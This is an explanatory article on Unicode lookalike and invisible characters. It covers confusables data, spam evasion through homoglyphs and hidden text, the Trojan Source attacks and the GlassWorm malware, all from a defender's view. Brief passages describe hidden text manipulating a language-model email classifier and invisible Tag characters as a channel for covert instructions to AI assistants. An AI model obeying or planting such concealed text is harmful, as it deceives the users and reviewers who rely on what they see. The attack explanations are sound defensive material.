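The test misses some imitations, several of which the Unicode Consortium lists as examples. "Circ1e", with a digit one in place of the l, counts as single-script Latin. So does a "Circle" containing letters from Unicode's mathematical alphabets, because those characters are common to all scripts. The General Security Profile excludes the mathematical letters, which NFKC would replace, but allows the digit.

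Software can control how much mixing it allows by choosing one of six restriction levels. Each level in this table permits everything that the levels above it permit.

| Level | What it permits |
|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | Characters of ASCII |
| Single Script | Any name whose characters share a script |
| Highly Restrictive | Latin together with Japanese, with Korean, or with Chinese characters and Bopomofo |
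| Moderately Restrictive | Latin with any one other Recommended script, except Cyrillic or Greek |
| Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts, such as Toys-Я-Us |
| Unrestricted | Characters outside the profile as well |

Chrome and Firefox now apply roughly the Highly Restrictive rule to domain names. Unicode's restriction levels measure how much a name mixes scripts, which is a poor guide to whether it deceives anybody. Toys-Я-Us fools no one but is allowed only at the looser fifth level, while "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes is allowed at the stricter second level.

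The Bengali digit four looks like an ordinary 8, so the Consortium defines a separate test for names that combine digits from more than one numbering system.

### How to compute a skeleton

The skeleton comparison takes two names and determines whether a reader could mistake one for the other. It relies on a data file called confusables.txt, in which each line gives a character and its prototype, the character or sequence that stands for everything of that shape. One line maps the Cyrillic letter es (U+0441) to Latin c (U+0063). A character with no line of its own is its own prototype. The Unicode Consortium defines the computation in four steps:

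1. Convert the name to NFD, a normalization form that works in the opposite direction to NFC and splits an accented letter into a plain letter and a combining mark.
2. Delete the default-ignorable characters, which are mostly invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The string "pаypal", with the Cyrillic а (U+0430) as its second letter, has the skeleton "paypal" in Latin letters. NFD changes nothing because none of the letters has an accent, and there are no invisible characters to delete. The third step replaces the Cyrillic а with Latin a (U+0061) and leaves the other five letters as they are. The company's real name goes through the same steps unchanged, so the two skeletons match and the names are confusable.

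Before these four steps, the software arranges the characters of names with Hebrew or Arabic letters in display order. It also swaps mirrored symbols, because a less-than sign points the other way in right-to-left text. The Consortium gives two short strings that each combine a capital A (one Latin, one Greek), a digit, an angle sign and a Hebrew letter. Their characters are stored in different orders, but the strings look the same in a left-to-right paragraph and different in a right-to-left one. Whether two names are confusable can therefore depend on the direction of the paragraph.

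The Consortium divides confusable pairs into classes according to the scripts of the two names:

| Class | Condition | The Consortium's example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script | The two names have a script in common | Croatian "ljeto" with lj as two letters or as one joined character |
| Mixed-script | The two names have no script in common | "paypal" in Latin letters and with Cyrillic а |
| Whole-script, a subclass of mixed-script | Each name is single-script, but in different scripts | "scope" in Latin and in Cyrillic |

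Whole-script confusables are the hardest to act on because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike that the test flags many legitimate words. The Unicode Consortium advises checking which scripts the lookalikes belong to and where the name appears. For example, the Latin word "circle" is normal under .com, and its Cyrillic lookalike is normal under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain. A browser might warn the user if either appeared under the other's domain. Of these two cases, Chrome's whole-script rule covers only the Cyrillic name under .com.

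### A skeleton is no substitute for the text

The Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". For example, the data maps m to rn, 0 to O and 1 to l, so "Room 101" would become "Roorn lOl". In a Russian sentence, the mappings would replace the Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones and leave the rest, so a language model would receive unfamiliar fragments in two alphabets in place of common Russian words.

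Skeletons also change between Unicode versions. A service that stores the skeletons of its usernames has to recompute them whenever it updates its Unicode data, or old and new names will no longer match correctly. The Unicode Consortium compares a skeleton to a hash code, a value that programs compute for comparison, not display.

Even when used only to compare strings, the method produces false matches by design. The Consortium made the relation transitive, so if one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first and third count as confusable whether or not they look alike. Dotted i and dotless ı are equivalent in the data because they look the same under an acute accent. A score for how closely two characters resemble each other would be more accurate, but the Consortium judged that it would need much more computation and better data.

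Some programmers adjust the mappings. *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, by Paul Wood, a programmer who writes as paultendo, surveyed software that checks for confusables. The chat server Ergo drops the mapping from m to rn to reduce false matches. The developer of libu8ident, a library for checking identifiers, called the default list "extremely buggy" and said it needed at least seven manual exceptions for ASCII and twelve for Greek.

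### Where the confusables data came from

Volunteers and engineers compiled the list largely by comparing characters in fonts. Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and Mark Davis later did the same for Windows and Macintosh fonts. Volunteers at Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies added more candidates, including some from native speakers of languages written in other scripts. The compilers then removed pairs that always looked different at common sizes. They gave priority to Allowed characters and to the fonts that operating systems use in menus and address bars, so the data is weaker for rare characters and unusual typefaces.

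Unicode's confusables data omits some lookalikes. *Response to PRI 451*, a 2022 comment to the Consortium, compared the data with ICANN's rules for domain names, which panels of local experts and users had drawn up, and found potential omissions. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo scanned 23,317 code points in 230 fonts. The 793 characters came from 96 scripts, and nearly half were vertical strokes from obscure scripts. The total probably overstates the risk to software that applies the General Security Profile first, since the profile restricts characters from little-used scripts.

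The file also cannot record that two different sequences look the same, because each entry starts from a single code point. The Tamil word *shri*, for example, has two spellings that begin with different letters but look identical on some very common platforms.

The Unicode Consortium keeps adding entries to its data on confusable characters. Its list of committee tasks dated 20 November (Unicode Consortium, 2026) includes eight pairs and one triplet of Chinese characters for a future version.

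### Where NFKC gives a different answer

Many programs run NFKC normalization on names before storing or comparing them. NFKC and the confusables data both replace unusual characters with plainer ones, but NFKC chooses replacements by a character's identity and the confusables data by its appearance. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* (February 2026) lists every character he could find that the two map to different Latin letters or digits, ignoring capitalization.

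| Characters | Number | Confusables data | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ), common in 18th-century printing | 1 | f | s |
| Styled forms of capital I, and the Roman numeral one | 16 | l | i |
| Styled forms of the digit 0 | 7 | o | 0 |
| Styled forms of the digit 1 | 7 | l | 1 |

In his first post, he called the confusables entries wrong for any system that normalizes its input. He softened this in a formal report, included in the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026), where he described the mappings as "correct visual assessments" and asked only for a note in Standard 39 about how they interact with normalization. In his follow-up post, he went further, noting that the 31 entries do apply in the skeleton computation and give the right visual answer, because it uses NFD, which leaves a long s unchanged. None of the systems he surveyed, including Chromium and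 the Rust compiler, ran NFKC in its confusables lookup.

The result of checking the username "ſteve", which starts with a long s, depends on the order of steps. If a service applies NFKC first, the name becomes "steve" and collides with any existing "steve". If it computes the skeleton directly, the result is "fteve", which matches no existing user. paultendo argues that no spoof gets through in either case because the software flags the input. That is true of software that rejects any character on the confusables list, but a service that only compares skeletons would find no match with "steve". Checking the General Security Profile as well as the skeleton works better than either check alone, and it closes this gap because a long s cannot occur in NFKC text and is therefore Restricted.

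The same posts give a rough measure of how well NFKC handles lookalikes. Of about 1,400 single characters that the data maps to a Latin letter or digit, NFKC converts 766 to ordinary ASCII text, maps the 31 to a different character than the data does, and leaves 605 unchanged, including Cyrillic а. A pipeline that relies on NFKC alone therefore handles a little over half of these characters. These counts use Unicode 16.0 data, and current figures may differ because the Consortium announced significant revisions to the confusables file for version 18.0.

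For version 19.0, the Unicode Consortium plans to add a section to Standard 39 on the "Scope and Non-Goals of the Confusables Data". The standard will also require NFC in place of NFKC for the part of an email address before the @ sign.

### Two invisible characters that languages need

The zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) and zero-width joiner (ZWJ) were exceptions with Allowed status until Unicode 15.0, when the Consortium moved them to the default-ignorable type, which made them Restricted. It noted that allowing them in programming-language names affects both usability and security. If an invisible character doesn't change how a word looks, somebody can use it to create two different names that look the same.

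In some languages the joiners do affect appearance, and sometimes meaning. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word spelled noon, alef, meem, heh, alef, yeh, which means "names of". With a ZWNJ between the heh and the second alef, it means "a letter", the kind sent by post. The ZWNJ stops the heh from connecting to the alef, so the two words look different.

Deleting every ZWNJ from a Persian document before a language model reads it would turn "a letter" into "names of". The model may or may not be able to infer the original from the rest of the sentence. The second step of a skeleton comparison also deletes the ZWNJ, so the comparison treats the two words as confusable although a reader can tell them apart. In a check for whether a username is taken, such a false match prevents one applicant from registering a name.

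Malayalam, spoken in southern India, and Sinhala, spoken in Sri Lanka, use the joiners to control consonant clusters. Both scripts have a sign called a virama that removes a consonant's built-in vowel, after which the consonant may fuse with the next one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs a ZWNJ after a virama to keep two consonants apart, and is misspelled without it. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a ZWJ to form the cluster in "Sri". The name is still legible without the space between its two words, but without the ZWJ the cluster has an unacceptable shape.

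For software that accepts such names, the Consortium defines where a joiner is allowed. A ZWNJ may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word, or after a virama and before another consonant. A ZWJ may follow a virama if no dependent vowel sign comes next. Programmers who readmit joiners under these rules have to declare that they have modified the profile. The checks take little time because most names contain no joiners.

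The rules reduce visual confusion but do not remove it. Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the other Tamil sequences the rules permit look the same with or without the joiner. The Unicode Consortium suggests that programmers who know the script accept a joiner only in that case.

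## Disguised words in spam and phishing email

The zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling needs, also turns up in phishing. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, includes an email in which the sender put non-joiners and zero-width spaces between the letters of the brand name Norton LifeLock. The recipient saw the usual name, but a filter that searched the message for it would not have found it. Spammers want the reader to understand every word, so they disguise words only from the software, whereas a lookalike domain deceives the reader and leaves the software unaffected.

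### Why a filter misses a broken word

Early filters searched for words such as "free" and "congratulations", which *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) lists as good indicators of spam. Senders responded by misspelling words, replacing letters with symbols, and putting dots, hyphens or spaces inside words. People can read these words easily, but a search for the exact spelling misses them.

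Statistical filters use word counts instead of a fixed list. The classic type, naive Bayes, records how often each word occurs in known spam and in legitimate mail. For a new message, it starts with the overall odds of spam and multiplies them by one ratio per word, the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, "funding" is 20 times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail, and "loan" is ten times as frequent. If the other words are neutral, a message with both words has odds of 200 to 1, or a spam probability of 99.5%.

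If the sender puts an invisible character inside each of the two words, the filter has no counts for the resulting strings. A typical filter ignores them or gives them a ratio close to 1, so the odds return to 1:1, although the recipient still reads "funding" and "loan". The sender can also leave the two words intact and add hidden words. Ten harmless words, each half as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail, divide the odds by 1,024 and reduce the spam probability to about 16%.

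*A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* reprints an advertisement for medicines with a dot inside nearly every suspicious word, and notes that a simple word-based filter would treat these as new words. It instead matches strings of characters, since a fragment such as "medica" suggests spam whatever follows it. It also recommends mapping disguised words back to real ones first, because a match on a whole word is better evidence than a match on part of one.

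A disguised word also becomes less effective as spammers reuse it. Once a filter has learned from enough copies, the disguised spelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because honest writers almost never use it. According to the 2016 review, this retraining drove spammers from one technique to the next.

### Lookalikes, invisible characters and text salting

Visible dots and misspellings may put the recipient on guard, but homoglyphs usually do not. Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020), in *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, showed that spam could get past existing filters when some of its letters were replaced with lookalikes from another alphabet. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), a study of services that relay traffic through home internet connections, found a real spam email containing a password written in monospaced digits from Unicode's mathematical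 characters.

Unlike homoglyphs, invisible characters don't depend on a font drawing two letters alike. Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) reported a steady rise in the use of soft hyphens, which mark where a word may break at the end of a line, and word joiners, which prevent a break. One phishing email had invisible characters in the text of a link, "Keep current Password", that led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. Another had a soft hyphen between each letter of its heading, which a reader could notice only by narrowing the window until the heading broke across lines.

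Most commercial email is a small web page, so a sender can also hide ordinary letters by formatting them with a font size of zero, the same colour as the background, or a position off the screen. Security researchers call this text salting. The hidden text may be random letters inside a brand name or whole paragraphs on an unrelated subject. Talos found a phishing email that impersonated a health insurer and contained the hidden phrase "FOUR yummy soup recipes just for you!" Another, in English, contained hidden French words that misled the language detection in Microsoft's filtering service.

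Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counted more than a million emails salted with hidden text between April and July in a single family of attacks, which promised expiring reward points and gift cards. The hidden text consisted of random stories, chat and project notes, full of words such as "puppy" and "book". Barracuda, which sells email security, argues that with generative AI this padding takes almost no effort to produce and senders can write a different story for every recipient.

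Salting can also affect filters that use language models, if the developer passes them the email's source code. Talos gave the source of one phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A little hidden text changed the model's assessment of the tone from neutral to positive, and more hidden text changed its assessment of the purpose from requesting action to scheduling a meeting. These two demonstrations don't show how often such an attack would succeed. Published tests with deliberate lookalikes are also scarce. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) included only five emails with unusual characters, all left over from old mail systems rather than deliberately substituted. The models classified these emails correctly in 42 of 45 attempts.

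### Normalization and suspicion

A filter can normalize text before searching it for words by deleting invisible characters and replacing variant forms. A spam filter can do this to a copy, so a Persian recipient still gets the original with its zero-width non-joiners, and the worst result is a false match. NFKC would convert the monospaced digits in the password to ordinary digits, but the filter needs Unicode's confusables data to handle lookalike letters.

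The characters that normalization removes can be evidence of spam, so a filter has to count them before deleting them. They are stronger evidence if they are rare in legitimate mail. Talos searched a month of customer-corrected classifications for formatting that hides content, and found it far more often in spam than in legitimate messages. But legitimate newsletters also hide content, such as invisible images that track whether somebody has opened the message and alternative layouts for phones and large screens. In 2021, Microsoft weighted its rules so that a message with one odd feature would get through, but an accumulation of them would trigger a response.

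Google changed the way its filter converts words into numbers. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small program that represents each word as 256 numbers. It starts from the code points of the word's characters, so it needs no vocabulary and can process any character. The researchers trained it on words from 157 languages, using 20 copies of each word, 16 of them with artificial typing errors. Training moved the numbers for altered and intact copies of a word closer together, so a classifier receives similar input for both. When 20% of words contained errors, classifiers that used RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than those that used other methods.

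Google (2023) reported that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%, compared with the component it replaced. Unlike most academic tests, this evidence comes from a working mail service. However, Google did not publish the underlying rates or separate spam with disguised words from other spam, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from recognizing disguised words.

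### Comparing the source with the screen

A filter can also process what the recipient would see. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024), Betts, Biddle and colleagues extracted two lists of words from each message. They took one from the source after deleting the formatting code, which is roughly the input of a simple filter. For the other, they displayed the message in a browser engine, took a screenshot and used optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the image into text.

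They compared the lists by Jaccard distance, the fraction of all listed words that appear on only one list. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no words in common. If a message displays 50 different words and the sender breaks one into two fragments, 3 of the 52 listed words appear on only one list. The distance is only 0.06, and a few OCR errors could produce the same result. If the sender instead hides a story with 150 other words, the distance is 0.75. The measure therefore detects padding much more easily than broken words, and the researchers inspected their sample by hand.

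The emails came from an archive of 8.4 million spam messages sent to addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers examined 984 of them, mostly in English and from 2003 to 2018, and found hidden content in 370. Whole added passages appeared in 214 emails and broken words in 186, with some overlap. Another 23 had complete words hidden inside suspicious phrases. This method disappeared from the sample after 2011, and the researchers suggest that it required too much knowledge of the filter. They chose emails to cover different years, lengths and Jaccard distances, so the 38% with hidden content is not an estimate of how common the practice was.

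Rendering emails is difficult because mail programs display the same message differently and some messages load content from a remote server. A sender can change that content after delivery or show different images to different people, so Betts and colleagues excluded the emails that loaded it, about 1.26 million of the 3.3 million with web formatting.

In *VBSF*, Hossary and Tomasin (2025) tested whether rendered text improves spam detection. They gathered 4,009 legitimate and 3,800 spam emails, mostly from public collections, and applied six standard classifiers to the source code and to the text that OCR read from an image of each email.

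| Classifier | Accuracy on source code | Accuracy on rendered text |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 94% | 96% |
| Decision tree | 95% | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 80% | 96% |
| AdaBoost | 96% | 96% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 89% | 91% |

They then added a neural network that classified the picture itself. A final classifier combined the network's result with those of naive Bayes and the decision tree, and reached 98.3%.

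These results are only indirect evidence about disguised words. Hossary and Tomasin used spammers' tricks to alter just a few of the emails, so most of the improvement probably came from removing formatting code that confused the classifiers. The reported errors are also too frequent for a real mail service. False positives of 1.2% and false negatives of 0.5% add up to the total error of 1.7%, so both must be shares of all test emails. If about half of those were legitimate, the system misclassified more than 2% of legitimate mail, or roughly one message in 43.

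### Tag characters in loan phishing

By 2025, Tag characters, the invisible copies of ASCII that some flag emoji contain, were notorious among security researchers because some language models can read text written in them. Microsoft's email security researchers began searching incoming mail for these characters, expecting to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported on 3 September that the researchers instead found a large phishing campaign that offered business loans.

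The first version of the search matched any Tag character, so it flagged legitimate messages that contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded those flags, most remaining matches came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages. About 21,000 messages matched on 8 February 2026. More than 1.3 million matched the next day, and the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. These figures cover emails that contained Tag characters, including those that Microsoft's other defences flagged.

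In the messages that Microsoft sampled, the sender had put a single Tag character inside words such as "funding" so that a search for the word would fail. The extra character can also change the tokens that a classifier receives. The messages contained no instructions to an AI. Spammers had long disguised words with zero-width spaces, but a filter that deletes them may not delete Tag characters. Microsoft advises defenders to remove both before matching, and to treat Tag characters outside flag emoji as a strong warning sign.

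That sign became reliable only when the campaign began. Before 9 February most matches were harmless, but the loan campaign later accounted for about 96% of them. Microsoft could distinguish the campaign's emails from harmless ones because the campaign also followed other patterns. On the first day it used 148 sender domains with names such as digitalcapitalboost, and the names of the 20 busiest were built from only 28 words. The emails went out on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends.

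The sender also weakened filters that rely on reputation rather than wording. The emails went through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good reputation among mail systems, and their links passed through its click-tracking domains. About 92% of the emails came from one block of 256 internet addresses, but legitimate newsletters use the same block, so a filter could not simply reject everything from it.

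Even so, Microsoft says that other layers of its filter flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the Tag characters. It lists sender, address, link and domain reputation, machine-learning classification, brand-impersonation detection and authentication checks. The filter can also run OCR on an image of an email, which would recover "funding" because the Tag character is invisible. Breaking up a word in the stored text doesn't change the domain name, the link or the image, so these layers can work when keyword matching fails.

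The 99% figure is Microsoft's assessment of its own product, and Microsoft did not break it down by layer. A breakdown would matter because a machine-learning classifier may depend on the same altered text as a keyword search. On the peak day, the remaining 1% would have been up to about 23,700 emails. Microsoft did not report how many of those its Tag detection caught or how many reached an inbox.

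ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system reaches the same verdict on a message with or without invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. Yet the campaign sent large volumes of email through ActiveCampaign for about three months. If the company's description is accurate for that period, its system would have let many of these emails through even without the invisible characters. Normalization restores the word "funding", but the filter still has to distinguish a fraudulent loan offer from a genuine one.

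Heavy use of Tag characters ended after 15 May, but the phishing continued without them. According to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, the security company Fortra had already documented the wider operation in September 2025, when the attackers were using ActiveCampaign to target applicants for US government-backed small business loans. A filter that depended on Tag characters would have missed the campaign before and after the period of heavy use.

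## Trojan Source and GlassWorm in source code

An attacker who tampers with source code wants the compiler to process a harmful instruction that the human reviewer overlooks. This is the reverse of a spammer's aim in breaking up the word "funding" so that the recipient reads it but the filter misses it. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed how bidirectional controls make such tampering possible. The two Cambridge researchers got the idea from their earlier use of these controls to mislead translation systems and filters for toxic content, according to the announcement, also titled *Trojan Source*, on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

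### Code that displays as different code

Large software projects accept changes from strangers and rely on at least one developer to review each change before it is merged. Boucher and Anderson considered an attacker who can propose a change to the target project or one of its dependencies, or post sample code where developers will copy it. Bidirectional controls survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems, so a developer may unknowingly bring them into a project.

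Most programming languages reject stray control characters among the instructions but accept almost any text in comments, which are notes for human readers that the compiler skips, and in strings, which the program handles as data. The bidirectional algorithm does not account for where a comment or string ends, so a control character inside one can change how the rest of the line is displayed. The compiler still processes the line in its stored order. The display change stops at the next line break.

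Most rearrangements of a line of code would look like nonsense and alert the reviewer. The finding was serious because the displayed order can also be valid code with a different meaning. Boucher and Anderson described three effects:

- **Early return.** An instruction that ends a function appears to be part of a comment, so the function stops before it has done its work. Their Python example seems to take 50 from a bank balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100.
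- **Commenting-out.** A check that appears to be active lies inside a comment and never runs. Their C example greets an ordinary user as an administrator.
- **Stretched string.** Words that seem to follow a string belong to it, so a comparison between two apparently equal strings fails.

They built working demonstrations in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity, the Ethereum smart contract language. Each program appeared to produce no output but printed "You are an admin." when it ran. In Python and SQL, all three effects produced ordinary-looking code, while an early return in C or Java left oddities such as an unusual end to the comment. The researchers got the same results with a Chinese and an Israeli text-encoding standard, so the weakness comes from supporting two writing directions and would remain if Unicode were replaced.

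Solidity was the only one of the twelve languages that already had any defence. Its compiler rejected some bidirectional controls but accepted others that also reorder text, so the demonstration still worked.

In October 2021 Boucher and Anderson tested their examples in ten editors and on three code-hosting sites. VS Code displayed the deceptive version, as did GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Sublime Text ignored the bidirectional control characters, and Notepad++ made them visible. Because editors colour comments differently from code, some examples showed odd colours in some editors, but the researchers expected most developers not to notice.

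### Two functions with one name

The paper also covers homoglyphs, which are listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2021-42694, while reordering is CVE-2021-42574. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions that both appear to be called sayHello, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н, so a line that seems to call the ordinary function can call the other one. An attacker could put a lookalike function into a library that many programs import. The researchers imagine a copy of a password-hashing function that returns the correct result but first sends the password over the network.

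The homoglyph demonstration worked in every language except assembly and Solidity, though not with every compiler. The GCC compiler rejected the Cyrillic name in C and C++. Rust's compiler accepted it but printed a warning about mixed-script confusables, which Boucher and Anderson praised as a precedent for other compilers.

Attacks that put invisible characters in function names mostly failed, because nearly every compiler already rejected those characters. But after the Trojan Source paper came out, open-source contributors pointed out that an invisible character that isn't a bidirectional control can also turn working code into a comment.

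### A search through a billion commits

To find out whether anyone was already using the technique, Boucher and Anderson used a search pattern that matched bidirectional controls opened inside a comment or string and never closed. GitHub ran it over more than a billion public commits from January to mid-October 2021. The pattern matched 7,444 commits, fewer than eight in a million, which led to 2,096 different files that were still public.

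Of these results, 98.8% were false alarms. Some were malformed strings in right-to-left languages, and others were control characters at the start of file paths. The researchers suspected that programming tools had inserted most of them. The remaining 1.2% used related techniques. They included a warning example in Slither (a tool that checks Ethereum contracts), some deliberately unreadable JavaScript, and several programs that disguise a file's type by reordering its name. Two recipients of the researchers' confidential reports had also been experimenting with the technique in public. Rust contributors searched every package ever submitted to the language's registry and found no attacks.

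The search pattern followed Java's rules for comments and strings, which differ from those of Python or SQL, and the search did not cover private code. Even so, the results make widespread use of the attack before November 2021 unlikely. They also suggest that a warning about unclosed bidirectional controls would seldom interrupt an honest developer, because matches were extremely rare, though nearly all were false positives.

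### Nineteen organisations, nine patches

Boucher and Anderson sent their first confidential reports on 25 July 2021 and gave recipients 99 days to prepare fixes before publication. All 19 companies and organisations they contacted confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had bug bounty programmes, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.

Some recipients dismissed the report quickly or pointed to their legal policies. Boucher and Anderson noticed that recipients tended to close a report at once if it didn't match a familiar type of vulnerability. Reports that named a specific product at risk got the best response. A CVE number would also have helped, but the supplier of the affected product normally issues it. The researchers finally had to ask MITRE, the US non-profit that issues CVE numbers as a last resort. On 18 October, MITRE issued two numbers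 against the Unicode specification itself. The same day, the researchers notified the security teams of 21 operating systems through a mailing list that allows at most 14 days of secrecy. They published on 1 November.

### A fault in the language or in the display?

The recipients disagreed about who should fix the problem. The compiler follows the language definition and the editor follows Unicode's algorithm, yet the reviewer still reads the wrong program. Java's maintainers said the attack was a matter for code editors and did not change the language. The LLVM project, which develops the clang compiler, worried about compilation speed and put its checks in a separate tool, clang-tidy. Opponents of compiler checks argued more generally that a compiler's job is to compile and that linters, which search code for suspicious or untidy passages, should do the checking.

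Boucher and Anderson accept that the flaw is strictly in the languages, not their compilers, but they still want compilers to act because a check there protects every project that uses the compiler. As a precedent, they cite "gets", an unsafe C function that already triggers a warning in most C compilers.

Java's maintainers have a point, since the stored file has only one meaning and the deception takes place on the screen. But developers also read code in terminals, web pages and chat windows, which fixing a few editors would not protect. A compiler check works wherever the reviewer read the code. Banning every bidirectional control would also ban proper formatting in Arabic and Hebrew comments, so Boucher and Anderson prefer to ban only unclosed controls. A control closed inside the same comment or string cannot reorder the code outside it. They want language definitions to include this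 rule and compilers to enforce it by default, with a further warning when a name contains mixed-script confusables. In the meantime, they advise organisations to scan code before each build and stop the build if the scan finds a control.

By the time of the paper's conference version in 2023, no language definition had changed, but many tools had.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust | Compiler reports an error for bidirectional controls in source code |
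| GCC | Compiler warns about misused bidirectional controls by default |
| LLVM | Check in clang-tidy, no warning in the compiler |
| Java | No change to the language |
| GitHub | Warning banner, with bidirectional controls shown as code points |
| Bitbucket | Bidirectional controls shown as code points |
| GitLab | Bidirectional controls and possible homoglyphs made visible |
| VS Code | Bidirectional controls and possible homoglyphs made visible |
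| Emacs | Highlighting for suspicious use of bidirectional controls |

Editors and code hosts released fixes quickly. VS Code began displaying directional characters by default in its October 2021 release because of CVE-2021-42574 (Visual Studio Code, *October 2021 (version 1.62)*, 2021). The Unicode Consortium later published a standard for displaying source code.

### What GitHub's banner left out

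GitHub's original banner, introduced in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, covered only the reordering weakness, so the homoglyph weakness remained. In May 2025, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, complained about it in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (Stenberg, 2025). A contributor had proposed a change to curl that replaced an ASCII letter with a lookalike character. Neither the reviewers nor the project's automated checks noticed, as Slashdot reported in *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue*. Gitea, a rival code-hosting program, highlighted a similar replacement when another developer tried it there.

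Stenberg expected little from GitHub and added his own check, which validates every UTF-8 sequence in curl's files. A strict check is practical for curl because most of its files are plain ASCII. On the day he published, GitHub told him it had opened an internal security issue and was working on a fix.

Two weeks earlier, GitHub had extended its banner to files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) explained that such text can make code appear one way and "be interpreted another way, especially by AI". It advised developers to open a flagged file in an editor such as VS Code, which highlights hidden characters by default, and decide whether the characters are necessary. In principle, by May 2025 both the largest code host and a leading editor warned about invisible text in general, including text meant for a language model.

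### A program inside an empty string

In October 2025 Koi Security reported malware in extensions for the VS Code editor and named it GlassWorm. Koi listed 13 infected extensions on Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's extension registry, and one on Microsoft's marketplace.

GlassWorm hides code in invisible characters, whereas Trojan Source reorders the displayed text. The malicious files contained a string that looked empty but held thousands of invisible variation selectors. A short visible routine converted the string into an ordinary program and ran it. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* compared one infected file in VS Code and in a hex editor, which displays raw bytes. The string had 6,492 characters, and VS Code displayed none of them. A check for bidirectional controls would have passed the file, because the attack did not need them. According to SecurityWeek,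 Koi's researchers said the hidden program looks like blank lines or whitespace in a code review.

Once it was running, the program looked up the address of its next stage in notes attached to transactions on the Solana blockchain, where defenders cannot delete them, and used a Google Calendar event as a backup. It stole passwords and access tokens for GitHub, Open VSX and npm (the main JavaScript package registry), and searched 49 kinds of wallet extension for cryptocurrency. It also gave the attackers remote control of the developer's computer and let them route their traffic through it.

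Like human reviewers, antivirus software missed the malware at first. Some versions came with compiled programs that decoded the hidden text. According to Endor Labs, somebody uploaded these programs in March 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, and none flagged them until the attack became public in October.

Koi called GlassWorm the first worm to target VS Code extensions because it used stolen credentials to infect more packages and extensions. The Eclipse Foundation disputed this. In *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, Barbero (2025) wrote that the stolen credentials could extend the attackers' reach but that the malware did not spread by itself. He also thought the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of victims, because bots and the attackers' attempts to look popular had inflated the count. Both sides had an interest in their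 version, since Koi sells protection against such attacks and the Foundation runs the registry that hosted the malware. They agree that the malware stole credentials, which is enough to explain how the campaign later reached other platforms.

The attackers had published some of the extensions with access tokens that developers had accidentally left in public code. Barbero's team revoked the tokens, removed the extensions and considered the incident closed on 21 October.

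### The campaign moves to GitHub

Ten days later the security firm Aikido found the same technique in projects on GitHub. A developer had noticed changes made under his name to several of his repositories. Ilyas Makari's *The Return of the Invisible Threat* describes the changes as realistic: small improvements and bug fixes in the style of each project, with one extra line at the end. The only other clue was that the committer's email address was "null". Makari suspected that the attackers had used a language model to write the plausible parts.

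Neither GitHub's website nor VS Code showed any sign of the hidden text, according to Makari, although some editors had marked the characters in the earlier Open VSX cases. GitHub had announced its banner for hidden Unicode text six months before. A possible explanation is that many emoji contain variation selectors, so a banner that appeared for every variation selector would appear on many harmless files. Microsoft's first search for Tag characters had the same problem with flag emoji.

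Aikido's reports could also lead a defender to block the wrong characters. They trace the technique to npm packages from March 2025 and describe the characters as belonging to the Private Use Area, a range of code points that Unicode leaves for organisations to define. But the code points in Aikido's reports on the GitHub attacks are variation selectors, which lie outside the private-use ranges. Endor Labs mentions both names for the invisible characters. A developer who blocked only private-use characters would have stopped none of the GitHub code that Aikido documented.

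The largest wave came in March 2026. Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, counted at least 151 GitHub repositories that the attackers altered between 3 and 9 March. Two npm packages and a VS Code extension followed on 12 March. The victims included a repository of Wasmer, which makes software for running programs in many environments, and a benchmark from the organisation behind OpenCode, an AI coding tool. Makari considers 151 an undercount because many affected repositories had already been deleted. He found the others by searching GitHub for the decoding routine, which the attackers could not hide as they had hidden the string it decodes.

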